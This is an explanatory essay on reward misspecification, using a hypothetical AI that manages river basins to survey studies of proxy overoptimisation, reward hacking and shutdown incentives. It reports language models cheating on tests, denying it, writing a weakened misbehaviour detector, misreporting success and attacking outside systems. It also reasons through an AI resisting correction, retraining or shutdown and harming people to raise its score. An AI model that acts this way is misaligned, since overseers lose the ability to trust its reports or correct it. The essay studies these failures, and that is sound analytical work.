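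Experiments on language models give some indirect reason to worry that a proxy's error may depend on true quality. Kwa and colleagues tested two reward models, which are AI systems that score a language model's answers, and found the scores mostly consistent with light tails. Yet earlier experiments had shown that optimising too strongly against such models makes the answers worse. Kwa and colleagues think this dependence explains why, though they allow that better searches might find heavy tails. Designers who checked the stability index on ordinary valleys and found normal-looking errors would therefore have only weak grounds for trusting it.

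How the steward gets its plans therefore matters a great deal. If it chooses from a hundred plans drawn up by water engineers, all of which keep the taps running, the table of normal errors is a reasonable guide. But if it can invent its own plans, it can search among those for which the index and welfare diverge.

### How much a safe objective has to specify

*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) calculates how much information about people's preferences a proxy must contain before a very capable AI can maximise it safely.

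Their theorem applies to objectives they call *consequentialist*, which score outcomes and ignore how the AI brought them about. The steward's index is one of these. Developers can instead score actions directly, as they do when they train an AI to imitate people. But they want consequentialist objectives because they can reward an AI for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it themselves.

In the model, the true reward of each outcome lies between −1 and 1. The AI has a proxy reward function, knows its environment completely, and follows the policy with the highest expected proxy reward. Marklund and colleagues compare the result with two baselines.

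The *contemporary value*, V₀, is the best average true reward that a policy can achieve if it contains no information about the environment or the designers' preferences. For example, a humanoid robot with an untrained neural network falls over and lies there, doing little good or harm. The *primordial value*, V̄, is the best average true reward that a fully competent AI achieves when it maximises a reward function unrelated to what people want. Marklund and colleagues expect V̄ to be much lower than V₀, because such an AI might rearrange the world into something unrecognisable.

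They then choose a safety threshold, V†, that is at least V̄ + σ̄/2 and at most V₀, where σ̄ is the standard deviation of true reward when the AI maximises the unrelated function. A *catastrophe* is an average true reward below V†. How bad that is depends on the threshold, so a catastrophe need not mean extinction.

Under this definition, catastrophe results from competence. Marklund and colleagues imagine a coding agent that maintains the software for an electricity grid and is scored on outages and simulated safety tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the limits that trigger them, then alters the simulator so that the tests still pass. A random agent would struggle to get even one change to the code accepted. The comparison with a random agent suits the steward less well, because the steward already controls the dams, and opening them at random could flood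 a valley.

The theorem also uses an outcome's *attainability*, the chance that a capable AI could bring it about if it tried, averaged over the environments it might turn out to be in. Let p be the highest attainability of any outcome, and let b stand for the baseline term V̄ + σ̄/2. If the AI's average true reward is at least V†, the proxy must contain at least

(1/p) × [V† log₂(V†/b) + (1 − V†) log₂((1 − V†)/(1 − b))]

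bits of information about the true reward function.

With a threshold of 0.5 and a baseline term of 0.01, the expression in square brackets is 0.5 × 5.64 − 0.5 × 0.99, or about 2.3 bits. If the most attainable outcome has a one-in-a-million chance, the proxy needs at least 2.3 million bits.

Marklund and colleagues use a simplified case to show where these factors come from. With the same numbers, suppose that every outcome is either safe or unsafe and that only 1% are safe. The outcomes fall into a million groups, only one of which will turn out to be possible. The designers must write the proxy before they know which one, but the AI can identify it and bring about the outcome in that group that scores highest on the proxy. For the result to be safe half the time, the proxy must give a safe outcome the highest score in about half the groups. Raising the chance from 1% to 50% takes at least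 2.3 bits per group, or 2.3 million bits in total.

Still, 2.3 million bits is only about 0.3 megabytes, roughly the text of a short novel. Each time a person says which of two outcomes is better, they provide at most one bit, so a hundred people each answering a hundred such questions a day could in principle reach the minimum in about eight months.

Marklund and colleagues call the requirement prohibitive because they are considering much larger numbers. In their coding example, an outcome is a complete record of future requests, data and logs, and specifying one might take terabytes. Since any given outcome is very unlikely to be attainable, the designers would need a contingency plan with perhaps millions or billions of outcomes. With the 2.3 bits from the earlier example, the formula reaches one terabyte only if attainability is about one in 3.4 trillion. Nobody has measured these quantities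 for a real system, so the theorem gives firmer support for how the requirement grows than for how large it is.

### Objections to the information bound

The theorem assumes that the rewards of different outcomes are independent. Under that assumption, an AI that learned it is terrible to cut off one village's water would have no evidence about the next village. People's preferences aren't like that, so an AI that had learned about a few villages could reasonably guess about the rest.

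Marklund and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and prove a second theorem allowing some generalisation. They divide outcomes into cells, where all outcomes in a cell have the same reward and different cells are independent. The bound keeps its form, except that p is now the attainability of the easiest cell to reach. They argue that this may not help much, because in a deterministic world, if the outcomes in a cell are all possible in the same environments, reaching the cell is no easier than reaching any one of them.

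Their reply works for narrow cells but not for broad ones. "Every town keeps its water" covers a huge number of outcomes, and a capable steward could bring about at least one of them in almost any environment. If people's preferences did divide into cells that broad, p would be close to 1 and the bound would fall to about 2.3 bits. The theorem would then no longer be a reason to think a safe proxy is hard to write, though it wouldn't prove that one is easy to write, because a lower bound only rules out smaller values. Marklund and colleagues leave a fuller treatment of generalisation to future work.

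Marklund and colleagues accept that designers can usually patch a particular failure once they identify it, but argue that there are too many possible failures to list in advance. They also agree that setting a permanent objective at the outset is a poor approach. Their theorem does not cover an AI that keeps learning about preferences while it works and asks when it is unsure.

A further objection is that no real system maximises perfectly, as the model assumes. Marklund and colleagues note that developers often stop training early and then deploy a system whose parameters no longer change. Such a system doesn't explicitly maximise a reward, but it might still behave as if it did, which they leave as a question for further research.

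Maier, Maier and David (2025) argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* that imperfect training creates a gap between what developers want and what they get, in addition to any gap caused by flaws in the objective. Every model has limited capacity, learns from limited data and comes from an imperfect search, so it never fully satisfies its training objective. They consider harmful over-optimisation the plausible default because good outcomes under strong optimisation require narrow conditions. The extra gap is real, but not knowing what form an error takes is weak evidence that it takes the worst form. A model that falls short of maximising its objective may also exploit the objective's flaws less.

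### Why a limited optimiser can do better than none

Marklund and colleagues also prove that a flawed proxy can be useful if the AI doesn't pursue it too hard, a result they call *Goldilocks' law*. The AI starts from a random choice among the best uninformed policies. It can shift its probabilities towards policies with higher proxy scores, but is penalised for moving away from the starting point. The best trade-off between score and penalty is to multiply each policy's starting probability by e^(λ × score), where λ sets the optimisation pressure, then rescale the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

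Suppose the steward has 100 plans and begins by choosing among them at random. Fifty do nothing, so their index score and true value are both 0. Another 49 restore some wetlands without hurting anyone, and their score and true value are both 1. The last plan takes the towns' water and has a score of 2 but a true value of −1.

| Optimisation pressure λ | Chance of the plan that takes the towns' water | Average true value |
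|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 0.48 |
| 1.5 | 7% | 0.69 |
| 4 | 52% | −0.05 |
| 6 | 89% | −0.78 |

Under light optimisation pressure, the steward mostly moves from doing nothing to restoring wetlands, because many plans of that kind are harmless. As the pressure becomes heavy, it mostly chooses the plan with the highest score, however rare that plan was to begin with.

The theorem states that however few bits the designers can convey, some proxy within that limit, combined with some positive λ, beats the contemporary value. It requires only that the best uninformed policies sometimes differ in true reward. In the proof, the proxy is a weak signal of the true reward plus random noise. At first, increasing λ raises the average true reward at a rate proportional to how much the policies differ, so a small enough positive λ always helps.

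The law does not guarantee that the designers' own index is such a proxy or that the improvement is large, and it gives no method for finding a safe λ. Maier and colleagues argue that developers cannot locate the breaking point in advance and so need a principled limit on optimisation. The table shows why watching the results may not be enough. At a pressure of 1.5, the average outcome is well above where it started, which would encourage the designers to increase the pressure, but the steward is already seven times as likely to take the towns' water.

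## What trained systems do with partial objectives

Researchers have trained agents that resemble small-scale ecosystem stewards, though only in simulations that run on an ordinary laptop. In *Deep reinforcement learning in World-Earth system models to discover sustainable management strategies*, Strnad, Barfuss and colleagues (2019) used reinforcement learning to steer simplified models of the world's climate and economy. They were looking for paths that policymakers could study, and had no plan to let an agent make real decisions.

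### Agents in charge of a model planet

Their simplest model has three quantities: the excess carbon in the atmosphere, the world's yearly economic output, and a stock of knowledge about renewable energy. At each step the agent can slow economic growth, support renewables through taxes and subsidies, do both, or do nothing. It must keep excess carbon from rising above 345 billion tonnes and output from falling below $40 trillion a year.

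Strnad and colleagues tried two reward functions that both seem reasonable for keeping a planet safe. The *survival* reward gives one point for every step inside the limits. The *boundary distance* reward gives more points the further the world is from the limits. Agents with the distance reward always headed for a state with no excess carbon, where output and renewable knowledge grow without end. Some agents with the survival reward did too, but others settled into a fossil-fuelled economy just inside the limits, with no renewable knowledge left. They had to intervene forever to avoid crossing a limit and could no longer reach the first state. The survival reward gave them no reason to avoid this outcome, because a step in either state earns one point.

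Human welfare enters this model only through economic output. Under the survival reward, a world economy of $41 trillion scores the same as one of $400 trillion, and the model doesn't represent who gets the money. Output grows by 3% a year minus a loss proportional to excess carbon, and in the model growth stops when excess carbon reaches about 350 billion tonnes, just above the carbon limit. An agent that keeps carbon below the limit therefore also lets the economy grow, unless it chooses to slow it. The modellers wrote into the equations the kind of link between nature and people that the steward's designers hoped for.

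The floor on output still affects what the agents do. Slowing growth halves the 3%, so the economy shrinks whenever excess carbon is above about 175 billion tonnes. The successful agents slowed growth and supported renewables at the start, then mostly dropped the slowdown before output hit the floor. Strnad and colleagues didn't train an agent on carbon alone. Such an agent would have been closer to the steward and would have had no reason to stop slowing the economy when output fell to $40 trillion, though it might have found the green path anyway.

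A larger model adds population, forests, temperature and other quantities, and replaces the floor on output with a minimum consumption of $7,850 per person per year. Agents protected nature throughout and subsidised renewables most of the time, but they delayed the carbon tax because an immediate tax would have pushed consumption below the minimum. The model's formula for wellbeing has a term for what ecosystems contribute to people's lives, but Strnad and colleagues set its weight to zero, so forests help people in the model only through the economy and the climate.

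Partway through training, agents often did nothing between years 20 and 60, stayed within the limits for decades, and then crossed the carbon limit after year 100. With much more training, they learned to act early. The half-trained agents failed at the objective they were trained on, so this was incompetence rather than a specification failure.

Wolf, Shawe-Taylor and colleagues (2023) returned to the three-variable model in *Can Reinforcement Learning support policy makers?*, testing more learning algorithms and rewards. One reward added a *policy cost*: the agent earned half the usual points in any step when it slowed growth or supported renewables, and a quarter when it did both. Another gave a point for reaching the green state, took one away for crossing a limit, and otherwise gave nothing. Under every reward, agents used both policies in three quarters of the first 50 steps and only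 supported renewables in the rest. Their actions then diverged, and agents trained with the policy cost did nothing as often as they could. Agents reached the green state most consistently with the plain distance reward.

The policy cost represents how hard it is for a government to change course, not how the change affects households, so the follow-up's reward accounted for human welfare no more than the original did. These agents also had only a handful of mild policies to choose from. They could not have starved a town to cut carbon emissions, whatever their reward, so their good behaviour is weak evidence of what an agent with more options would do.

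### Who writes the reward

Somebody gave ecosystem services a weight of zero, and the number appears in an appendix. *Power and Accountability in Reinforcement Learning Applications to Environmental Policy* (Chapman, Scoville and colleagues, 2022) argues that such choices give power to the people who build these systems. Developers use that power most obviously when they write the reward function, but they also decide what the agent can observe and do, and others may come to accept those decisions without question as a description of reality.

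Their simplest example is an agent that sets fishing quotas, observes the number of fish in one stock and earns reward for the harvest. If it could also observe the other species in the sea, or could close areas to fishing instead of setting a quota, it would learn a different policy from the same reward. In the World-Earth case the options include a carbon tax and subsidies, and Chapman and colleagues point out that private companies have a financial interest in which options the list contains. Elected officials might still make the final decision on a problem that someone else had defined.

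The paper was written when reinforcement learning in environmental policy was mostly a proposal, so it is an argument about what could happen, not a record of abuse. It still adds a difficulty to the first premise. Designers checking what their index leaves out would also have to check what the simulator leaves out, because an agent can't learn to protect villages that aren't in the simulator.

### Faster traffic and longer commutes

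*The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) tested whether more capable agents do more damage with a wrong reward. The researchers used four simulated tasks: controlling cars in traffic, setting restrictions in a pandemic, giving insulin to a diabetic patient, and playing the Atari game Riverraid. They wrote nine misspecified rewards. Some gave the right considerations the wrong weights, some replaced one concept with a related one, and some measured the right thing over too small an area. Each task also had a true reward, which the agent never saw. The researchers varied the agent's capability by changing the size of its neural network, the length of its training, and how finely it could act and observe.

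In the best-known traffic case, cars join a busy highway from a ramp. Simulated human drivers control most of the cars, and the agent controls the acceleration of the rest. The true goal is a short average commute, and the proxy is high average speed. Higher average speed usually means a shorter commute. Agents with small networks let their car merge, and traffic flowed reasonably well. Agents with larger networks stopped the car on the ramp. Merging slows the many cars already on the highway, so stopping the car raises the average speed, but it also lengthens the average commute because the stopped car makes no progress.

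An invented example shows how average speed can rise while the average commute gets longer. Ten cars have to travel one kilometre. If the tenth car merges, everyone drives at 20 metres per second and arrives in 50 seconds. If it stops, the other nine drive at 25 metres per second and arrive in 40 seconds. Average speed rises from 20 to 22.5, even with the stopped car counted as zero. But if that car takes ten minutes in all, the average commute is 96 seconds, up from 50. Speed can't fall below zero, whereas a delay has no upper limit, so the stopped car can lower the average speed only by a limited amount, however long it waits. A stability index that includes a town only as one low reading among thousands would have the same flaw.

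True reward dropped suddenly in several of the tests, including this one. Pan and colleagues call this a *phase transition*, by analogy with water freezing. Up to some level of capability, more capable agents scored higher on both proxy and true reward. Beyond it, the agents switched to a different kind of behaviour, and proxy reward rose while true reward fell. The sudden drop is easy to understand in the traffic case, because a car either merges or doesn't. Someone who tested only the smaller networks would have seen both measures improve and might have expected that to continue.

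In the insulin task, one proxy measured the risk to the patient's health but left out the cost of treatment, and one pandemic proxy left out the political downsides of restrictions. Some of the nine proxies did not lower the true reward as agents improved. The researchers chose the rewards to study misspecification, so their results don't show how often a carefully chosen proxy fails. But they are good evidence about cause, because the reward stayed the same while the agent's capability changed. In the terms of the third premise, the weaker agents had the same preferences as the stronger ones but hadn't found the harmful policy.

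### How far a learned score can be pushed

Developers of language models often train a reward model to predict which answers people would prefer, and use its scores as the proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured how quickly those scores stop being useful.

"Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization" used a large reward model in place of human judgement, because asking people to rate every answer would have cost too much. The study treated this *gold* model's scores as the truth, used the model to label pairs of answers, and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. It then optimised a language model against a proxy and checked the results with the gold model.

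They used two methods of optimisation. In *best-of-n*, the language model writes n answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. The other method was reinforcement learning. For both, they measured how far the policy had moved from where it started with d, the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions. The gold score followed

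best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β log d)

where α is roughly how fast quality improves at first and β is how strongly the proxy's errors pull it back. The values of α and β depend on the method and on the proxy. In both formulas the gold score rises, peaks and falls, while the proxy score keeps going up.

For best-of-n, the divergence is log n − (n − 1)/n, so we can convert d into a number of answers, n. The table uses invented values, α = 1 and β = 0.25.

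| Answers compared | d | Gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 1 | 0.75 |
| 147 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 22,000 | 3 | 0.75 |

Choosing the answer a proxy scores highest out of 22,000 gives the same quality as choosing its favourite out of six, with several thousand times the effort. If the proxy's errors were normally distributed and independent, comparing more answers would always help, so the result is worse than that theory predicts. With larger proxy models, or proxies trained on more data, quality peaked higher and later but still declined afterwards.

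The gold model is the experiment's main weakness. It was itself trained on human preferences, so an answer that both it and the proxy wrongly scored highly counted as good. A small reward model's errors relative to a large one may also differ from a large one's errors relative to people. The curves are therefore stronger evidence for the general shape than for the location of the peak, and they don't show how far a steward could safely optimise a stability index.

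*The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (Rogero, 2026) describes a harmless example from 2026 in a deployed product. OpenAI wanted ChatGPT to have a likeable, "nerdy" personality and trained a reward model to encourage it. The reward model happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned goblins and similar creatures. ChatGPT learned to mention them, OpenAI used its answers to train later models, and several versions of ChatGPT kept mentioning goblins and gremlins.

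### Language models with several needs to balance

An AI steward responsible for people as well as marshes would need to keep several quantities in a good range for a long time. *BioBlue* (Pihlakas et al., 2025) tested language models on small versions of this problem. In one test, the model had to harvest a renewable resource without exhausting it. In others, it had to keep one or more needs near a target, where too much was as bad as too little, or divide its effort between goals that both mattered.

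The models often began well. Some runs succeeded to the end, but in others the models later began to maximise one quantity without limit, ignoring the target they had been keeping to and neglecting the other needs. They usually didn't recover. Pihlakas and colleagues take the good early performance as a sign that the models understood the task, and describe the failures as resembling a runaway optimiser rather than general confusion.

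The instructions in these tests covered every need, so the proxy was not at fault. Designers who responded to the valley's dry taps by adding drinking water to the index would be relying on the steward to keep balancing it against ecosystem stability for decades, and a trial of a few months might not reveal a later failure to do so. But the simulations were very simple, and the models Pihlakas and colleagues tested are now well behind the best. Their study is a reason to run long trials of newer models, but we can't use it to predict the results.

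### Language models that cheat on tests

Most of the recent evidence comes from programming, where automatic tests are a convenient proxy for working code. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI evaluation organisation METR, describes models that got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the task set-up. The models disavowed such strategies when METR asked about them.

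Telling a model not to cheat made little difference in METR's figures, which Rogero reproduces. The model cheated in 80% of attempts without such an instruction, 70% when told not to reward hack, and 95% when told to use only methods that the task's designer had probably intended. The differences between these rates deserve little weight without the number of attempts, but all three rates are high.

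More recent models have done similar things. Rogero describes a June 2026 analysis by the coding company Cursor, in which an AI auditor reviewed 731 attempts by Claude Opus 4.8 at a set of programming problems. The auditor judged that the model had retrieved a known solution instead of working one out in 63% of the successful attempts. In July 2026, OpenAI models attacked the AI company Hugging Face and several other victims, apparently to cheat on tests they had been set. Cheating also occurs in ordinary use. The research organisation Transluce examined transcripts of people working with coding agents and found that nearly 2% contained severe cases of misreported success or weakened monitoring.

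Pan and colleagues' result suggests that more capable models will cheat more, but the evidence on language models is mixed. Rogero reports that Cursor found more cheating in more capable models, except among OpenAI's GPT models. The benchmark ImpossibleBench gave the same result except for Anthropic's Claude models, and another, SpecBench, gave the opposite result. The evidence may be mixed because a more capable model can find more ways to cheat but can also solve more problems honestly, so it has less to gain from cheating.

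Work on task difficulty fits this explanation. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) tested 13 leading models on multi-step tasks with realistic shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or guessing the answer from nearby metadata. According to Rogero's summary, models that didn't cheat on the standard tasks sometimes did on harder versions. A steward would eventually face hard versions of its own task. It could easily raise a stability index by restoring a drained marsh, but once such gains ran out, it could raise the index only by steps that are difficult, harmful to people, or dishonest.

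Rogero wrote his overview for MIRI, an institute that has long warned of catastrophe from AI, so his selection may lean towards alarming cases, though he also reports the findings that point the other way. His list is best read as a record of what models have done, because the analyses he draws on used different tasks and definitions of cheating, so their percentages can't be compared.

### Whether learned cheating spreads

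Cheating on coding tests would be a much larger problem if learning to do it also changed how an AI behaves elsewhere. Anthropic tested this in November 2025, and The Decoder's *Strict anti-hacking prompts make AI models more likely to sabotage and lie* describes the study. Researchers gave a model hints about how to manipulate rewards and then trained it in real programming environments. The proxy was the score from those environments, and the intended goal was working code. The model learned to cheat, as the researchers expected. It also began to reason about harmful goals, cooperate with imaginary criminals and pretend to follow safety rules, although nobody had trained it to do so. When researchers asked it to help with code for the safety study itself, it wrote a weakened tool for detecting misbehaviour.

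Further training on human feedback corrected only part of the problem. The model behaved well in conversation but still misbehaved in programming tasks, so testing it by chatting would have missed the fault. Misbehaviour also spread more when the training instructions strictly forbade cheating than when they allowed it, which suggests that the spread depends on what cheating means in context as well as on the cheating itself.

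*Shallow Beliefs* (2026) independently reproduced the main effect, using a simple open-source training environment and four or five runs per condition. In another experiment, *supervised finetuning on low harm reward hacking generalises*, models trained to cheat on tasks where cheating did minor harm also cheated on tasks where it did serious harm. Their success rate on the serious tasks rose from 28% to 78%. All the tasks were synthetic and had a similar structure, so the models generalised less than that increase suggests.

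Anthropic's follow-up of August 2026 had different results. According to the blog Astral Codex Ten, Qi and colleagues trained a version of Claude on the worst training environments they could find, including malformed tasks that rewarded cheating. The resulting model, which they nicknamed "Hacker Opus", cheated readily on benchmarks. On safety tests unrelated to hacking or grading, it did no worse than the ordinary model, and it refused to help with a terrorist plot. But it did things it otherwise refused to do when the researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

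According to the blog, this could be extremely good news, because bad habits from graded training may stay within graded tasks. It is less reassuring for a steward, which would be scored all the time, because every decision about a dam or a field affects its monthly index. If the August result holds more widely, a model could be kind and sensible when villagers talk to it and still behave like a test-taker when it allocates their water. The two Anthropic studies used different training set-ups, and it isn't clear which difference explains why misbehaviour spread so much further in the earlier one.

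### How much current models differ

In December 2026 the AI security company Gray Swan (2026) launched a public comparison of leading models called the Frontier Hazard Tracker. One of its 17 benchmarks measures reward hacking. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* gives these rates across 25 scenarios:

| Model | Developer | Reward hacking rate |
|---|---|---|
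| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google DeepMind | 62.8% |

Gray Swan's own announcement gives a range of 0.7% to 9.5% for the best OpenAI and Anthropic models and lists a slightly different set of models, so the exact ranking at the top is uncertain. This uncertainty is far smaller than the gap between the top and bottom models. Gray Swan also does private evaluations for AI companies, but it pays for the public ones itself and has a published policy on conflicts of interest.

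The spread is hard to reconcile with the idea that any capable AI will exploit whatever score it gets. Some of the most capable models available are near the bottom of the range, yet until shortly before the comparison, researchers were finding high rates in models from the same two companies. Something in how developers train these models must affect the result, but the comparison doesn't identify what. It also doesn't show how the best models would behave on tasks harder than those 25 scenarios, and Thaman found that cheating returned on harder tasks.

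A model's rank also depends on the hazard. When Gray Swan tested resistance to malicious instructions hidden in documents, two other Google models, Gemini 4 Argon and Gemini 4 Carbon, did best. A single overall safety score for each developer would hide these differences, much as a global stability index can hide the state of one lake.

### From test scores to a global index

The experiments support a limited form of the third premise. Trained systems find policies that score well but fail the intended goal, and in the traffic simulation, making the agent more capable was enough to cause this. They do this without being told to, and language models often do it against instructions. It would be unreasonable to assume that a strong optimiser scored on a stability index would overlook ways to raise it at people's expense.

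A rate of exploitation that looks excellent in a benchmark may still be too high for a system that makes many large decisions and is hard to undo. Suppose an AI steward makes one major decision a month, and each has an independent 0.8% chance of exploiting the index against its designers' wishes. The chance of at least one such decision in ten years is about 62%. The 0.8% rate comes from short software tasks, and nobody knows whether the rate would be higher or lower when managing a river basin.

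Most of the language-model results also concern a different fault from the one that empties the steward's towns. A coding agent that rewrites its tests has tampered with the measurement. The steward would do the same if it fed false readings to its own sensors, and people might fare rather well in that case, since a steward with a perfect fake index would have no further reason to take their water. In the thought experiment, the steward raises the real index by taking real water. The traffic agents are closer to this, because average speed really did go up. A low score on Gray Swan's benchmark is therefore encouraging evidence of honesty, but it is weaker evidence of what a model would do when an honest way to raise its score hurts someone the score leaves out.

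The other large gap is scale. Apart from the July attack and some cases in ordinary coding work, the harm in these studies stayed inside simulations and test environments that researchers could reset. The researchers also had a second measurement to compare with the proxy, such as the commute time or the gold score. The steward's designers would have surveys and complaints, which arrive later and cover less. None of these experiments gave a capable agent a realistic river basin, an index of the basin's stability and control over which towns get water. The World-Earth agents had the most similar job, and their harshest option was to slow the economy for a while.

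## Whether the AI would understand what was meant, and whether people could correct it

A steward that could run a continent's rivers would know a great deal about people. It could predict that people would leave a town without water, and that its own designers would be horrified. Many people who hear the thought experiment object that such a clever system would never confuse "keep the ecosystems stable" with "take everyone's water". If they are right, the third premise fails, because the steward would find the ruinous states and reject them.

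### Knowing the goal and pursuing it

The steward ranks plans by the index it predicts for each, and it uses what it knows about people to make those predictions. Suppose one plan leaves the taps running and brings the index to 80. Another takes the towns' water and brings the index to 90, unless the designers reverse the plan, which would leave the index at 60. A steward that knew nothing about its designers would take the water. One that understood them might predict a 50% chance that they would reverse the plan. The second plan's expected index would then be 75, so the steward would leave the taps running. If it later found a way to cut that chance to 10%, perhaps by waiting for a drought to blame, the expected index would rise to 87 and the steward would take the water.

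The AI never misunderstands its designers, but it uses its knowledge of what they want only to predict what they will do. Understanding them therefore makes it behave better while they can stop it, but worse once they no longer can.

A technical agenda from the research institute MIRI, quoted in Matthew Barnett's *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023), draws a comparison with evolution. People who learn that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction do not start to find contraception abhorrent. The example shows that it is possible to know a purpose without sharing it. It is weaker evidence that AI systems will usually turn out this way, because developers, unlike natural selection, can inspect and retrain what they have made.

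### An instruction in words and a reward in code

Whether the AI would understand what was meant depends largely on how the system uses the index. If the designers type "maximise the ecosystem stability index" to a language model trained to be helpful, the model would treat the instruction as evidence of what they want. It would probably ask about the towns, as a newly hired river engineer would.

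If the stability index is the reward function, the AI has no written instruction to interpret, and the reward calculation does not include the designers' reasons for choosing stability.

A real steward might combine the two. Its developers could take a well-behaved language model, instruct it in words, and then train it further on the monthly index. At first, its habit of reading instructions sensibly would protect the towns. But further training strengthens whatever raises the index, and that habit would sometimes lower it, so the training could weaken the habit.

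Evidence from current models fits this picture. A year after his post, Barnett wrote that language models usually carry out instructions as the user meant them. He recalled that around 2015, AI safety theorists often imagined a system that would follow an instruction such as "make as many paperclips as you can" to its literal extreme. Language models rarely do this in ordinary conversation. But the models that METR caught cheating on programming tasks often cheated even when told to use only intended methods. This broke the letter of their instructions as well as the spirit, so they weren't taking the instructions too literally. The steward works for a score, as those models did, so their behaviour is a better guide to how it would act than a friendly conversation is.

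### Why a short list of values may not be enough

Designers who accept that the objective must include people still have to decide how much detail to specify. In his 2007 essay *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that no short description of the objective would be safe. He imagined an Outcome Pump, a device that makes any outcome its user specifies more likely. Your mother is trapped in a burning building, so you ask for her to be as far as possible from its centre. The gas main explodes and throws her body into the air. If you forbid explosions, she falls from a window and breaks her neck.

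Each patch fails because the user cares about many things the request omits: her life, her health, her state of mind, perhaps the dog that ran for help. A human rescuer shares these concerns and never considers blowing up the house. Yudkowsky concluded that the only safe device is one that judges outcomes by all the criteria its user would. In a 2024 note, he added that the essay is about how much information an AI's preferences would have to contain, and does not claim that a superintelligence would fail to understand people.

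Another of his essays, *Value is Fragile* (2009), claims that leaving out a single value can destroy nearly everything worthwhile. His main example is boredom. A mind with every human value except the dislike of repetition might find one excellent experience and replay it forever. A mind that valued enjoyable feelings, but not their connection to real events, would feel that it had helped a friend without helping anyone. A mind that did not value conscious experience might make real discoveries with nobody conscious to enjoy them.

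Complexity and fragility are separate claims, and fragility is harder to defend. All three examples delete something central, so they don't show that every small error is ruinous. In the earlier example with two goods, overrating stability threefold did far less harm than leaving people out.

The steward's index fails because it leaves people out altogether, and fragility isn't needed to explain that. Fragility matters when the designers try to repair the index. If they add water, food, health and schooling, the steward might keep everyone in identical settlements with excellent clinics and forbid anyone to leave, because migration makes water demand harder to predict.

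### What language models changed

Barnett argued that language models had made one part of this problem easier than MIRI expected. He distinguished producing an explicit function that can evaluate outcomes about as well as an ordinary person from getting an AI to maximise that function. He thought MIRI had treated both as hard. As evidence, he cited a talk in which Nate Soares of MIRI told the story of Mickey Mouse and the enchanted broom, which floods the room because its objective includes only a full cauldron.

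Barnett thought GPT-4 had not completely solved the first task but was probably on the way to an adequate solution. It gives sensible answers to moral questions, and anyone can read them. He argued that this is more than understanding, since an AI that merely understood human values could lie about them or keep quiet. He did not claim that GPT-4 cares about human values. His point suggests an obvious remedy for the steward. Before opening a dam, it could send the plan to a language model and ask whether people would think it good.

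Yudkowsky replied to the post that he had never expected a superintelligence to have trouble predicting human judgements. He said that getting a concept into an AI's preferences is a different and harder problem than getting it into the AI's predictions. Barnett objected that he had explicitly disowned the claim Yudkowsky was answering. Much of the exchange concerned what MIRI had said years earlier, which does not affect whether the remedy would work.

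Another commenter said that an instruction to dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answers what is good is also very short, and that nobody thinks it solves alignment. Others answered that a stranger on the phone lacks context and is too slow to consult on every decision, whereas a language model built into the system could follow the system's reasoning as it went. That would make the model more convenient to consult, but the steward would still have to give weight to the model's answers.

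Optimisation pressure is also a problem for the remedy. If the steward submits a single plan drawn up by engineers, a language model's opinion of it is probably useful. If the steward searches a million plans for the one the model rates highest, the model's opinion becomes a proxy, and the plans may get better and then worse, as answers did in the experiments on learned reward models. Vojta Kovarik, who also replied to Barnett, accepted that current models care about people's preferences and their own guardrails. He doubted that this would survive much stronger optimisation, and said he would be more optimistic if developers could make models that resist manipulation by users without relying on separate filters.

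Barnett's argument therefore weakens the claim that nobody could write down a usable description of human values. But it doesn't affect the third premise for a steward that maximises a stability index, because that steward never uses the description.

A steward may not need the whole description, either. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be* argues that much of the safety people get from an AI's motives will come from its refusal to take rogue actions, and less from its wanting the same long-term future as they do. A steward that would not cut off a town's water, however much that raised the index, could be safe in that respect without having any view about boredom. The essay acknowledges that this reply leaves some standard concerns unanswered. One of them is Yudkowsky's second accident, in which explosions were banned and the device killed the mother in another way. A steward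 that treats the refusal as one more constraint on its search could leave the water running and make the town unliveable by other means.

### Why a maximiser resists correction

The designers could tolerate a steward that doesn't share their aims if they could always switch it off or rewrite the index. The fourth premise is that they wouldn't do so in time. In the example with the two plans, the steward gained from making intervention less likely. In *The Basic AI Drives* (2008), the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that nearly any goal gives a capable system a reason to do this. A system can't pursue its goal while it is switched off, so staying on is useful whether the goal is stable marshes or winning at chess.

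The same reasoning applies to changes to the goal. Suppose the designers plan to replace the stability index with a survey of well-being. The steward still scores outcomes only by stability. It predicts that the marshes would get less water after the change, which would lower stability, so it scores the improvement as a loss.

Penalising the steward when people object doesn't remove its incentive to prevent correction. Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump has an Emergency Regret Button, and the device assigns a hugely negative value to any future in which the user presses it. After the explosion, the user reaches for the button, but a burning beam falls on him before he can press it. A steward that lost points for each complaint could raise its score by closing the complaints office so that people couldn't complain.

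*The shutdown problem* (2024), by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, is about designing an agent that shuts down when someone presses a button, doesn't try to prevent or cause the pressing, and otherwise pursues its goals competently. He proves three theorems suggesting that agents that meet some harmless-looking conditions will often try to influence whether the button is pressed, even when this puts them at a disadvantage.

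Balancing the incentives is difficult. Suppose the steward expects an index of 90 if it keeps running and 60 if it is shut down, which gives it a reason to prevent shutdown. If the designers award it 35 extra points for being off, shutdown is worth 95, and the steward has a reason to flood a village to frighten people into pressing the button. An award of exactly 30 makes it indifferent, but if a wet spring then raises the value of running to 91, it again has a reason to prevent shutdown.

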